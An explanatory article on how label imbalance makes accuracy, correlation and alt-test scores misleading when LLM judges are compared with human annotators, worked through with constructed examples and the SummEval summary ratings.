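# How label imbalance distorts agreement measures when LLMs are checked against human annotations

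## Checking an LLM's labels against human labels

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the labelling that people used to do. A social scientist who studies how newspapers frame climate change can have an LLM answer the same yes/no questions about thousands of articles. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice can have a second LLM mark each of the chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. Researchers tend to call the LLM an annotator in the first case and a judge in the second, but in both cases it assigns each item a label, which is either a category or a grade on a scale.

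Researchers can check an LLM's labels before relying on them by having several people label a sample of the items, then calculating a single number that summarises how well the LLM's labels match theirs. This number can be misleading under label imbalance, when one label is much more frequent than the others in the sample. An LLM can then score well without distinguishing between the items, or score badly despite matching people on almost every item.

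LLM judges are now widely used, at least in research on text generation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. Among those from 2025, 46% did, and 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, only 254 reported checking it against people. The survey itself used LLMs to extract the facts from each paper, and eleven researchers went through 110 of the papers by hand as a check. On whether a paper used an LLM judge, the final LLM answer matched the settled human answer 95% of the time, while the two people who first read each paper agreed with each other 89% of the time.

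*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs respect the norms of research integrity, used a more typical check. Three people independently labelled 1,000 model responses, using the same rubric as the LLM judges. The researchers then compared each judge with the majority vote, the label that most of the human annotators gave an item. A majority vote is convenient because it turns several opinions into one, but it hides any disagreement between them. The three people were unanimous on 88.3% of the responses, and at least one of them dissented on each of the rest.

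*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for LLMs that look up documents before they answer, reports a smaller check in which two people labelled 100 examples. The LLM gave the same label as one of them on 96% of the examples and as the other on 95%. The two people agreed with each other on 97%.

### Three questions behind one number

People may use a figure like 96% to answer any of three questions, and it can be useful for one but misleading for another.

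Checking whether an LLM's labels are correct requires a reference label that counts as true. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, want to choose the judge that best compares models on measures such as how often they break safety rules, so they care about whether its labels match the truth rather than whether they are consistent with some other source of labels. In practice, the labels treated as true usually come from people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explicitly assume that people either do not disagree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol, and that the resulting label is true. A judge's errors carry over into whatever its labels are used for. In an extreme case that Lee and colleagues describe, a judge that marks every response as correct gives every model a 100% success rate, however bad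 the model is.

**Does the LLM agree with people?** This comparison treats neither annotator's labels as the correct answers, so swapping the two annotators should not change the result. The question is older than LLMs and comes from projects that needed to know whether several human annotators were applying the same instructions in the same way. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, separates reliability from validity. High agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, but not that they are measuring the right thing, since annotators who follow the same biased guidelines can agree and all be wrong. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because some items can reasonably be read in more than one way.

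*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure, the alt-test, for deciding whether an LLM may replace a human annotator. The paper argues that the usual measures cannot settle this because there is no general standard for how high a score must be. The alt-test takes its standard from the human annotators. It leaves out one human at a time and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or the left-out human better matches the remaining humans. The LLM passes if it does well enough against at least half of the humans, according to a statistical test that makes some allowance for the LLM's lower cost.

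The results of Calderon and colleagues show that this question and the question of correctness can have very different answers. In one task, crowd workers chose among 16 possible relations between two words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the majority vote on only 38% of the items and passed. In another task, where experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority vote on 68% of the items and failed, even though the test made a larger allowance for its low cost. Much of the difference comes from how often the humans agreed with each other. Any two crowd workers agreed on about a third of the word relations, so 38% was a respectable score, while the experts agreed with each other about two thirds of the time. The second task also had fewer items per annotator, which makes the test harder to pass.

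### The two-by-two table

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is raw agreement, the share of items they label the same way. If one annotator's labels are treated as correct, this share is called accuracy.

An agreement score combines different kinds of mistake. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open-weight models judged whether passages were relevant to search queries. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, disagreed with the human assessors on about 46% of the passages in one collection. It was more generous than the humans on 45% of the passages and stricter on fewer than 2%. The raw agreement of 54% doesn't show that almost all the disagreements were in the same direction.

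When there are only two labels, one common and one rare, a two-by-two table separates the two kinds of mistake. The rows show each item's true label (or its majority-vote label), the columns show the annotator's label, and each cell shows the number of items with that combination.

| | Annotator gives the rare label | Annotator gives the common label |
|---|---|---|
| **Item truly carries the rare label** | a (caught) | b (missed) |
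| **Item truly carries the common label** | c (wrongly flagged) | d (correctly passed) |

In medical testing and machine learning these cells go by the names true positives (a), false negatives (b), false positives (c) and true negatives (d). Four quantities follow from them:

- Raw agreement, or accuracy, is (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).
- Prevalence is the share of items that truly carry a given label, here the rare one: (a + b) / (a + b + c + d).
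- Sensitivity is the share of truly rare-label items that the annotator labels rare: a / (a + b).
- Specificity is the share of truly common-label items that the annotator labels common: d / (c + d).

Prevalence is a property of the sample and doesn't depend on who labels it. Sensitivity and specificity describe the annotator, and each is calculated from one row of the table. Which label "sensitivity" refers to is a convention, and swapping the labels only swaps the names of the two measures. Lee and colleagues use "sensitivity" for correct responses, which may well be the more common kind in an easy test, but here it always refers to the rare label.

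A scale with more than two grades has to be split into two categories before its labels fit in a two-by-two table. The search collections that Yu and colleagues used grade passages from 0 to 3, and by convention 0 and 1 count as not relevant and 2 and 3 as relevant. Moving the cutoff would change the prevalence of relevant passages even if every grade stayed the same.

Two other families of measures are meant to do more than count matches. Correlation measures whether two annotators' ratings rise and fall together from item to item, so it can be perfect even if one annotator always scores a point higher than the other. Chance-corrected measures, the best known of which is Cohen's kappa, are designed to discount the matches that two annotators would produce if they labelled independently, each keeping their own label frequencies.

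### Where imbalance comes from

Labelling is often meant to find something uncommon, and safety grading is the clearest case. Collot and colleagues describe a set of 1,000 items for testing judges, of which 8.3% were safety violations. They explain that people who build such sets can seldom balance the labels, because they don't know the true labels while collecting items and examples of rare behaviour are expensive to collect. A good set, they add, must also include responses from several models to capture the biases peculiar to each.

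Small samples make this worse. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 labelled items are enough for the alt-test in most cases. At a prevalence of 8.3%, a random sample of that size would contain only about four to eight violations, and only those items would test the LLM's ability to spot violations.

In search evaluation, the mix of labels depends on which documents the dataset's builders give the assessors. *NormasTCU* (2026), a search dataset in Brazilian Portuguese, includes 437 query-document pairs on which the human annotators agreed fully. One relevance grade accounts for 360 of these pairs, and the other two account for 66 and 11. Including only unanimous pairs can also skew the mix if people agree more easily on some grades than on others.

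Quality ratings cluster at one end of the scale when the systems being tested rarely make the mistake being rated. SummEval is a collection of machine-written news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5. The majority vote on consistency with the source article is a 5 for 89% of the summaries.

Some checks avoid this problem. The 100 examples for *RAG-Safety-Bench* came from both the "true" and the "false" conditions, so neither could be missing from the sample. Tasks that ask which of two answers is better also tend to produce balanced labels, as Collot and colleagues note, but judging answers one at a time can produce imbalanced ones. Imbalance therefore depends on the task and the sampling method, and is not by itself evidence of how good the annotators are.

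### An example with 100 items

Suppose several people read 100 summaries and, by majority vote, label 89 as faithful to the source article and 11 as containing an error. This sample is made up, but it has the same 89-to-11 split as the SummEval ratings. "Faithful" is the common label, and "contains an error" is the rare one, with a prevalence of 11%. For now, we assume the majority vote is correct.

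Two annotators now label the same 100 summaries. The first is a constant annotator, which labels every summary "faithful", the more common label. It therefore labels all 89 faithful summaries correctly and none of the 11 faulty ones.

| Constant annotator | Says "contains an error" | Says "faithful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contains an error** | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| **Faithful** | 0 | 89 | 89 |
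| **Total** | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The second, the discriminating annotator, usually tells faithful summaries from faulty ones. It correctly labels 76 of the 89 faithful summaries and 9 of the 11 faulty ones.

| Discriminating annotator | Says "contains an error" | Says "faithful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contains an error** | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| **Faithful** | 13 | 76 | 89 |
| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

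The discriminating annotator uses the rare label 22 times, twice as often as the majority vote does, because it wrongly flags 13 faithful summaries. An editor looking for the faulty summaries could reread those 22 and find nine of the 11. The constant annotator flags no summaries, so it wouldn't help the editor find any of the faulty ones.

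## Why accuracy rises and correlation can turn negative

Anyone who chose between these two annotators by accuracy would pick the constant one. It matches the majority vote on 89 of the 100 summaries, an accuracy of 0.89, while the discriminating annotator matches it on 76 + 9 = 85, an accuracy of 0.85. But the discriminating annotator's correlation with the majority vote is 0.51, and the constant annotator's is undefined because its labels never vary.

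### Accuracy depends mostly on the common label

The number of matches in the two-by-two table is a + d. The a items are the rare-label items multiplied by sensitivity, and the d items are the common-label items multiplied by specificity. Dividing by the total number of items gives:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative labels respectively. For the constant annotator, it is 0.11 × 0 + 0.89 × 1 = 0.89. For the discriminating annotator, it is 0.11 × 0.818 + 0.89 × 0.854 = 0.85. At this prevalence, one extra percentage point of specificity raises accuracy about eight times as much as one extra point of sensitivity.

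The constant annotator gets every common-label item right, so another annotator is more accurate only if it catches more rare-label items than it wrongly flags common-label ones (a > c). The discriminating annotator catches nine faulty summaries but wrongly flags 13 faithful ones, so its accuracy is 0.85, four points lower. Its developers could raise its accuracy to 0.89 by making it flag nothing, but it would then be useless to the editor.

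The constant annotator's accuracy is one minus the prevalence of the rare label, so it rises as that label becomes rarer. It is 0.50 in a balanced sample, 0.89 in this one and 0.99 if only one summary in 100 is faulty. If the discriminating annotator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its accuracy rises only from 0.84 to 0.85. The discriminating annotator is therefore more accurate than the constant one whenever the prevalence is above about 15%. Two research teams could rank the same two annotators in opposite orders only because one team's sample contained more faulty summaries.

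Calderon and colleagues point out that this applies to the SummEval consistency ratings, where an annotator who always chose 5 would have an accuracy of 0.89. That figure correctly measures the share of labels the annotator gets right, and if all mistakes were equally serious, the constant annotator really would make fewer serious mistakes. The figure is misleading only as evidence that the annotator can tell one summary from another.

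### Three correlations that become one

Correlation is meant to capture exactly that ability. Researchers who compare LLMs with people mostly use one of three versions, all of which run from −1 to 1:

- **Pearson's correlation** uses the ratings themselves. For each item, we take the distance of each annotator's rating from that annotator's own average, and multiply the two distances. The average of these products is the covariance. Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two annotators' standard deviations, which measure how much each one's ratings vary.
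- **Spearman's correlation** is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. Items with the same rating share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.
- **Kendall's correlation** compares items two at a time. A pair is concordant if both annotators put the two items in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The version called tau-b is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the square root of (pairs the first annotator rates differently × pairs the second annotator rates differently).

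These can give quite different values on a five-point scale, but when there are only two labels they are always equal. Suppose we code the rare label as 1 and the common label as 0, and write n for the number of items. The covariance is then (ad − bc) / n², and the standard deviations are √((a + b)(c + d)) / n and √((a + c)(b + d)) / n. Pearson's correlation becomes a quantity known as the phi coefficient:

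phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Spearman's correlation equals Pearson's here because there are only two ranks, one shared by all the items labelled 0 and one by all those labelled 1. Replacing the labels with ranks therefore only shifts and stretches the scale, which doesn't change Pearson's correlation.

For tau-b, a concordant pair has one item that both annotators label rare and one that both label common, so there are *ad* concordant pairs. A discordant pair has one missed item and one wrongly flagged item, so there are *bc* discordant pairs. The first annotator gives the two items different labels in (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) pairs, and the second does so in (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*) pairs. Tau-b therefore has the same numerator and denominator as phi.

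This three-way equality appears in *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) and in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compares agreement measures on a million two-by-two tables. Both papers also report that the Matthews correlation coefficient, popular in machine learning, is identical to phi. A researcher with yes/no labels therefore can't avoid a problem with one of these measures by switching to another.

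For the discriminating annotator, phi is (9 × 76 − 2 × 13) / √(11 × 89 × 22 × 78), or about 0.51. For the constant annotator, the numerator and denominator are both zero because its labels never vary. Pearson's correlation and phi are both undefined in this case, according to *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between correlation measures. An undefined result differs from a zero, which would be a finding that the two sets of labels vary without any relation to each other.

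An almost constant annotator has a defined correlation, but a single label can change it substantially. If the constant annotator had flagged one summary and that summary was faulty, its correlation with the majority vote would be 0.29 and its accuracy 0.90. If the summary was faithful, the correlation would be −0.04 and the accuracy 0.88.

Something similar happens whenever the scores being compared hardly vary. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), people and GPT-4o graded several models' answers to questions from Japan's national school tests. Each model's accuracy as graded by people was then correlated with its accuracy as graded by GPT-4o. For the open-ended questions in the Japanese-language test, the correlation was close to zero across all the models and −0.598 without the open-weight models. There were only four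 such questions, and the models all scored near 25% by the human grades. One reported correlation was about 0.000000000000000014, which is a computer rounding error, and the paper itself calls it not meaningful.

### How close agreement can produce a negative correlation

Two annotators can agree on nearly every item and still have a negative correlation. Suppose the first gives the rare label to a share p of the items and the second gives it to a share q, but never to the same item. If their labels were independent, they would both use the rare label on a share pq of the items. The actual share is zero, so the covariance is 0 − pq. The standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Dividing the covariance by both gives:

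phi = −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)))

This is negative however small p and q are. The annotators disagree only on the items that one of them labels rare, so their raw agreement is 1 − p − q, which is close to one when both shares are small.

Two annotators label 100 items. The first labels three as rare, and the second labels four others as rare. They agree on the remaining 93, so raw agreement is 93%, but phi is −√(0.03 × 0.04 / (0.97 × 0.96)), or about −0.04. If one of the second annotator's four rare labels had instead been on an item the first also labelled rare, raw agreement would be 95% and phi would be 0.26.

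| First and second annotator | Both rare | Only first rare | Only second rare | Both common | Raw agreement | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote and constant annotator | 0 | 11 | 0 | 89 | 89% | undefined |
| Majority vote and discriminating annotator | 9 | 2 | 13 | 76 | 85% | 0.51 |
| Three and four rare labels, no overlap | 0 | 3 | 4 | 93 | 93% | −0.04 |
| Three and four rare labels, one overlap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 94 | 95% | 0.26 |
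| Two annotators tossing coins | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |

One item decides the sign because the overlap expected from independent labels is only 3 × 4 / 100 = 0.12 items. The actual overlap has to be a whole number, so it is either below 0.12, which makes phi negative, or well above it. No value between −0.04 and 0.26 is possible with these label frequencies. (Cohen's kappa turns negative in the same situation and for the same reason.)

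However, phi can't be strongly negative when two annotators agree on most items. If they agree on 90% of them, phi can't be lower than about −0.05. The formula above gives the lowest phi possible for those label frequencies when p + q ≤ 1. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives the same minimum for links between two kinds of nodes in a network.

Label frequencies also limit the maximum phi. Phi reaches 1 only if the two annotators label every item the same way, which requires them to use the rare label equally often. The discriminating annotator flags 22 summaries and the majority vote flags 11, so the annotator's phi could not exceed 0.66 even if it flagged all 11 faulty summaries.

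Pohle and colleagues regard this as a serious defect in a measure of dependence, meaning how much one label reveals about the other. Their example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died, compared with 2 of 199 vaccinated patients. Phi is just 0.23, which looks like a weak relationship. Yule's Q, one of the measures they prefer, is 0.86. It is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), and it can reach 1 or −1 whatever the label frequencies are. They still consider phi useful for measuring how close two sets of labels are to being identical, such as a classifier's predictions and the true outcomes. Checking an LLM against human annotators is usually a task of that kind.

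Switching to Yule's Q would also make this problem much worse. For the two annotators whose rare labels never overlap, ad is zero, so Q is −1, the lowest possible score, despite raw agreement of 93%. If their rare labels overlapped on one item, Q would be 0.88. Q measures how far the overlap is from what independence would produce, but it doesn't account for how few items that comparison is based on.

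### The code example from the alt-test paper

Calderon and colleagues show the same effect with a constructed example of 104 items rated on a five-point scale. The first annotator rates the first four items 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives the other 100 a 5. The second gives the first 100 items a 5, and rates the last four 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both give the middle 96 items a 5, so raw agreement is 92%, but Pearson's correlation is −0.03 and Spearman's is −0.04.

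The two-label formula explains these values well. If we treat every rating below 5 as the rare label, each annotator uses it on 4 of 104 items, and the two sets don't overlap. The formula then gives −0.04.

In this example, the correlations depend far more on which items get the low ratings than on the exact ratings. Suppose the second annotator's 4, 3, 2 and 1 had gone to the first four items instead. The annotators would rank those four items in opposite orders and still not give any of them the same rating. Yet Pearson's correlation would be 0.66 and Spearman's would be 0.999, because both annotators would have rated the same four items lower than the other 100.

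These are correlations between two annotators' ratings of the same items. Calderon and colleagues report a different kind of negative correlation on SummEval, between two ways of ranking LLMs.

### Most pairs of items are tied

Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the same items, but in an imbalanced sample most items have the same human label, so the labels don't rank them against each other. In the SummEval consistency ratings, the majority vote is 1 for 2% of the summaries, 2 for 7%, 3 for 2%, 4 for almost none and 5 for 89%. The probability that two randomly chosen summaries have the same rating is the sum of the squares of these shares. This means about 80% of pairs are tied, and the human ratings don't show which summary in those pairs is better.

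A sample of 100 summaries with exactly this split would contain 4,950 pairs, and the majority vote would rank one summary above the other in only 1,011 of them. Of these, 979 pair a summary rated 5 with one rated lower, and only 32 pair two summaries both rated below 5. A five-point scale used this way is very close to a yes/no label, and a rank correlation depends almost entirely on whether the LLM rates the same 11 summaries below the rest.

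Tau-b makes some allowance for ties, since an LLM that copied the human ratings exactly would score 1, but it makes less allowance when the LLM uses a finer scale than the annotators. If an LLM gives all 100 summaries different scores and correctly orders all 1,011 pairs that the annotators rated differently, it makes no mistake that can be detected from the human ratings. But because it leaves none of the 4,950 pairs tied, its tau-b is 1,011 / √(1,011 × 4,950), or 0.45. Its Spearman correlation would be at most 0.54. A researcher who read either figure as mediocre performance would be penalizing the LLM for giving different scores to summaries that the annotators rated the same.

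### Does correlation penalise these annotators unfairly?

Calderon and colleagues present their code as an example of a problem with correlation, which they say may "penalize" annotators who mostly give the common label even when their labels overlap substantially with other people's. They are right if we want to know how often two annotators give the same label. We couldn't tell from a correlation of −0.04 that the annotators agreed on 92% of the items, since two people tossing coins would also get a correlation of about zero but would agree on only about half.

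Correlation isn't designed to measure how often annotators agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately. Across the 13 studies in the review that reported correlations between LLM judges and experts, the median was 0.69.

The low correlation looks fair as a measure of shared information. Pohle and colleagues show that with two possible labels, phi is zero only when the annotators' labels are independent. In the example with three and four rare labels, knowing that the first annotator flagged an item gives no reason to expect that the second did too. If the items were chatbot answers and the rare label were "unsafe", the annotators would agree that most answers were safe but would not agree on any unsafe ones. A company that replaced one annotator with the other would get a completely different list of answers to investigate.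 Calling the low correlation a penalty assumes that the 93 easy matches should count for more than they do.

A sample with very few rare labels can't establish whether two annotators' labels are related. Suppose that over a very large set of items, the first annotator used the rare label on 3%, the second on 4%, and both on 1%. The correlation (phi) would be 0.26, which is modest. A random sample of 100 items would still have a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing no item that both labelled rare. The sample correlation would then be negative, or undefined if either annotator never used the rare label. If their labels were independent, the chance of no overlap would be 89%. A slightly negative correlation in a sample of this size is therefore only weak evidence that the labels are unrelated. With 500 items, the chance of no overlap would be under 1% if phi were 0.26 and about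 55% if the labels were independent, so finding no overlap would be much stronger evidence against the modest correlation.

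## SummEval, where two measures rank the same LLMs in nearly opposite orders

Researchers often compare several LLMs and keep the one with the best score. Most measures rank the LLMs similarly, so the choice of measure usually makes little difference. SummEval is an exception. When Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 on it, the LLM whose ratings had the lowest correlation with the experts' ratings also had the highest advantage probability, the measure their paper recommends for choosing between LLMs.

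### The ratings

SummEval contains summaries of 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Sixteen summarization models each summarized every article, which makes 1,600 summaries. Three experts, who had all written papers on summarization, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, describe these roughly as follows:

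- **Coherence:** how good the sentences are as a whole.
- **Consistency:** whether the facts match the source article.
- **Fluency:** how good the individual sentences are.
- **Relevance:** whether the summary includes the right content.

Each expert therefore gave 6,400 ratings. Any two experts' ratings differed by about half a point on average, and the average Pearson correlation between them was 0.74.

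Calderon and colleagues had six LLMs rate the same summaries: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1, and a small open-weight model from Mistral AI, called Mistral below. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that SummEval's experts assessed five summaries side by side, while studies of LLM judges have the LLMs rate one summary at a time or compare two, often with different instructions and scales. The experts could therefore compare each summary with four others when scoring it, which an LLM rating a single summary can't do.

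### How the alt-test works

The alt-test compares the LLM with one human at a time:

1. Leave out one of the human annotators. In SummEval, two experts remain.
2. For each item, measure how far the LLM's rating is from the remaining humans' ratings, and do the same for the left-out human. For ratings on a scale, the distance is the root mean squared error: square the differences from the remaining humans' ratings, average the squares and take the square root. (For categories, the test uses the share of the remaining humans who gave the same label.)
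3. Give the LLM a point if it is at least as close as the left-out human, and give the human a point if the human is at least as close as the LLM. If they tie, both get a point.
4. Divide each one's points by the number of items. The LLM's share is its advantage probability over that human.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's share is higher than the human's share minus an allowance, epsilon, for the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend an epsilon of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
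6. Repeat this for every human, with a correction for running several tests, and count how many humans the LLM beats. The share it beats is called the winning rate, and the LLM passes if this is at least one half.

Suppose three experts rate a summary 5, 5 and 4. We leave out the third expert and compare that expert's rating and the LLM's with the two remaining 5s. Whichever is closer gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The LLM alone gets a point if it gives a 5, both get one if it gives a 4, and the expert alone gets one if the LLM gives a 3.

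To compare LLMs with each other, Calderon and colleagues average the advantage probability over the humans. The winning rate is too coarse for this, because with three humans it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The average is the probability that the LLM's rating is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen human. It is 1 for an LLM that always gives the mean of the human ratings.

Some researchers use the advantage probability without the test. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did so because each of its 288 annotators rated only 10 pairs of texts, too few to test the LLM against each person.

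### The reversal

The experts' majority vote was a 5 for 89% of the summaries on Consistency and 88% on Fluency. The LLMs' results on these two aspects were:

| LLM | Consistency: share of 5s | Pearson | Advantage probability | Fluency: share of 5s | Pearson | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.62 | 0.44 | 3% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
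| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 9% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 97% | 0.10 | 0.87 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Mistral gave nearly every summary a 5 on Consistency. It had by far the lowest correlation with the experts but by far the highest advantage probability. It beat all three experts in the alt-test, and no other LLM beat any of them. GPT-4o had the highest correlation and the second-lowest advantage probability.

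Kendall's tau can compare two rankings of the LLMs just as it compares two annotators' rankings of items. Calderon and colleagues report an average tau of 0.92 on their datasets with categories and 0.84 on the others, excluding SummEval. For SummEval, they say only that tau is negative. We calculated the values below from the paper's tables, which round to two decimal places.

| Aspect | Experts' share of 5s | Tau, all six LLMs | Tau without Mistral |
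|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 25% | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 22% | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | 88% | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Consistency | 89% | −0.73 | −0.60 |
| All four together | – | −0.47 | −0.20 |

The two measures therefore rank the LLMs in nearly opposite orders only on Consistency, but this is enough to make the overall figure negative. Mistral's advantage probability, averaged over the four aspects, is 0.62, the highest of the six LLMs. Its average on Coherence and Relevance is only 0.57, the lowest of the six, but on Consistency and Fluency it is 0.68, and the next highest is Llama 3.1's 0.44.

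### Why giving more 5s helps

An LLM's advantage probability on Consistency depends mostly on how often it gives a 5. If all three experts gave a summary a 5 and the LLM gave it a 4, the LLM is further from the remaining two experts than the left-out expert is, whichever expert is left out. The LLM gets no points for that summary, and it would get the same result with a 1, because the test records only who was closer and not by how much.

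Such summaries are very common. *ReFeR* (2024), a study of LLM evaluators, counts more than 1,300 summaries with a score of 5 for Consistency and more than 1,100 for Fluency. These counts are lower than a majority vote would give, probably because the study averages the experts' ratings, so a summary scores 5 only if all three experts gave it a 5.

Ranking the six LLMs by their share of 5s on Consistency gives almost the same order as ranking them by advantage probability (tau = 0.87). Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini swap places. The LLMs that gave more 5s tended to have lower correlations with the experts (tau = −0.60), so advantage probability and correlation favoured different LLMs.

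In the extreme case, an LLM that rated every summary one point lower than the experts did would score zero on any summary the experts all rated the same, even though its ratings correlated perfectly with theirs.

GPT-4o's ratings showed a milder version of this. It gave a 4 to 44% of the summaries and a 5 to 34%. Its ratings averaged about 4.0, compared with 4.7 for the experts and 4.95 for Mistral. Stureborg and colleagues saw the same tendency in the older GPT-4, which often gave summaries low Consistency scores while people mostly gave them a 4 or a 5.

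If a researcher uses the ratings as they are, for instance to report an average score, GPT-4o's strictness is an error that correlation can't detect. But it is fairly easy to correct. Counting GPT-4o's 4s and 5s as a single grade would put 78% of the summaries in the top group, much closer to the experts' 89%. This kind of correction wouldn't help Mistral, because it gave almost all the summaries the same grade.

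The choice of scale also affects correlations. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate SummEval on several scales. Its Kendall correlation with the experts on Consistency was 0.36 on a 1 to 5 scale, 0.43 on a 1 to 10 scale and 0.42 on a 1 to 100 scale. These differences are noticeable but much smaller than the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral.

*ReFeR* interprets the imbalance in the opposite way. It argues that small models such as Gemma-2-9B get higher correlations because they often give uniformly high scores, as the experts do, while models such as GPT-4o-mini are penalized for following the guidelines more strictly. Gemma-2-9B may well have had higher correlations in that study, but uniformly high scores can't be the reason. An LLM that gives few lower scores can have a high correlation only if it gives them to summaries that the experts also scored lower. Mistral's scores were the most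 uniform on Consistency, and its correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini.

Mistral's rare use of lower grades doesn't fully explain that low figure either. If we reduce the ratings to two labels, "5" and "lower than 5", an annotator that gives a lower grade to 3% of the summaries could still correlate at up to about 0.50 with experts who do so for 11%. Mistral falls far below this limit because many of its few low grades went to summaries that the experts considered consistent.

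### Why Fluency doesn't show the same reversal

The experts' ratings are as imbalanced on Fluency as on Consistency, yet the tau for Fluency is slightly positive, so imbalance alone isn't enough to reverse the rankings. Calderon and colleagues say only that imbalance partly explains the negative result.

The difference comes from how the LLMs used the scale. On Fluency, the experts' most common grade was 5, but every LLM except Mistral gave a 5 to fewer than 10% of the summaries. Because these LLMs almost always missed that grade, their advantage probabilities were all between 0.15 and 0.21. The small differences among those probabilities mostly followed the LLMs' correlations, so tau is 0.74 without Mistral. Mistral gave a 5 to 37% of the summaries and had the highest advantage probability despite the lowest correlation. Including it lowers tau to 0.14.

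On Consistency, the other five LLMs varied much more, from 18% to 58%. Llama 3.1 gave the most 5s of the five and had the lowest correlation, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the fewest and had the second-highest correlation. The rankings are therefore still reversed without Mistral. The reversal happens only when the LLMs differ widely in how often they give the common label and those that give it most often are worse at telling the items apart. LLMs that all gave the top grade about as often as the experts did would probably not show it.

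The type of error may also matter. Most summaries that the experts marked down for Consistency got a 2, while most marked down for Fluency got a 3. Serious factual mistakes may be easier for an LLM to notice than slightly awkward sentences, and the five stricter LLMs had higher correlations on Consistency.

### Six LLMs are very few

Six LLMs form only 15 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.13. Some of the correlations are also almost equal. On Consistency, the correlations for Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 are all between 0.52 and 0.54. Ordering these three to best fit their advantage probabilities raises tau for Consistency from −0.73 to −0.47, which is still clearly negative.

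If the two rankings were unrelated, the probability of a tau as low as Consistency's −0.73 would be about 3%. But Consistency has the most extreme tau of the four aspects, and the probability that at least one of four would be this low is about 11% if we treat them as independent. The probability of a tau as low as the overall −0.47 is 14%. The six LLMs also aren't a random sample of all LLMs, since they include two pairs in which both LLMs come from the same company.

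The tau values alone are therefore weak evidence that the two measures would disagree about other LLMs. The scoring rule is better evidence, because it implies that an LLM giving nearly all 5s will do well on these items, no matter how many other LLMs are compared.

### Four examples in the prompt

Calderon and colleagues also tried adding four randomly chosen examples, each with its majority-vote rating, to the prompts for the four OpenAI and Google models. The table shows each figure without and with the examples. The last three columns cover all four aspects and are averages over 100 random samples of 100 items.

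| LLM | Share of 5s, Consistency | Share of 5s, Fluency | Pearson | Advantage probability | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% → 84% | 1% → 64% | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0 → 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% → 74% | 0% → 62% | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.77 | 0 → 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% → 80% | 1% → 68% | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.76 | 0 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 34% → 66% | 3% → 58% | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.74 | 0 → 0.28 |

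The examples made the LLMs much more generous on the aspects where the experts were generous, but they did not simply raise every rating. On Coherence, the experts gave a 5 to only a quarter of the summaries, and even with examples no LLM gave a 5 to more than 19%.

Two of the four LLMs now passed the alt-test on average, which Calderon and colleagues attribute to the closer match between the LLMs' and the experts' distributions. A comparison with another prompt supports this explanation. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before rating, its correlation rose to 0.58, the same as with examples, but its advantage probability rose only to 0.67, compared with 0.74 with examples. Because the correlations were the same, the difference in advantage probability probably comes from how GPT-4o used the scale.

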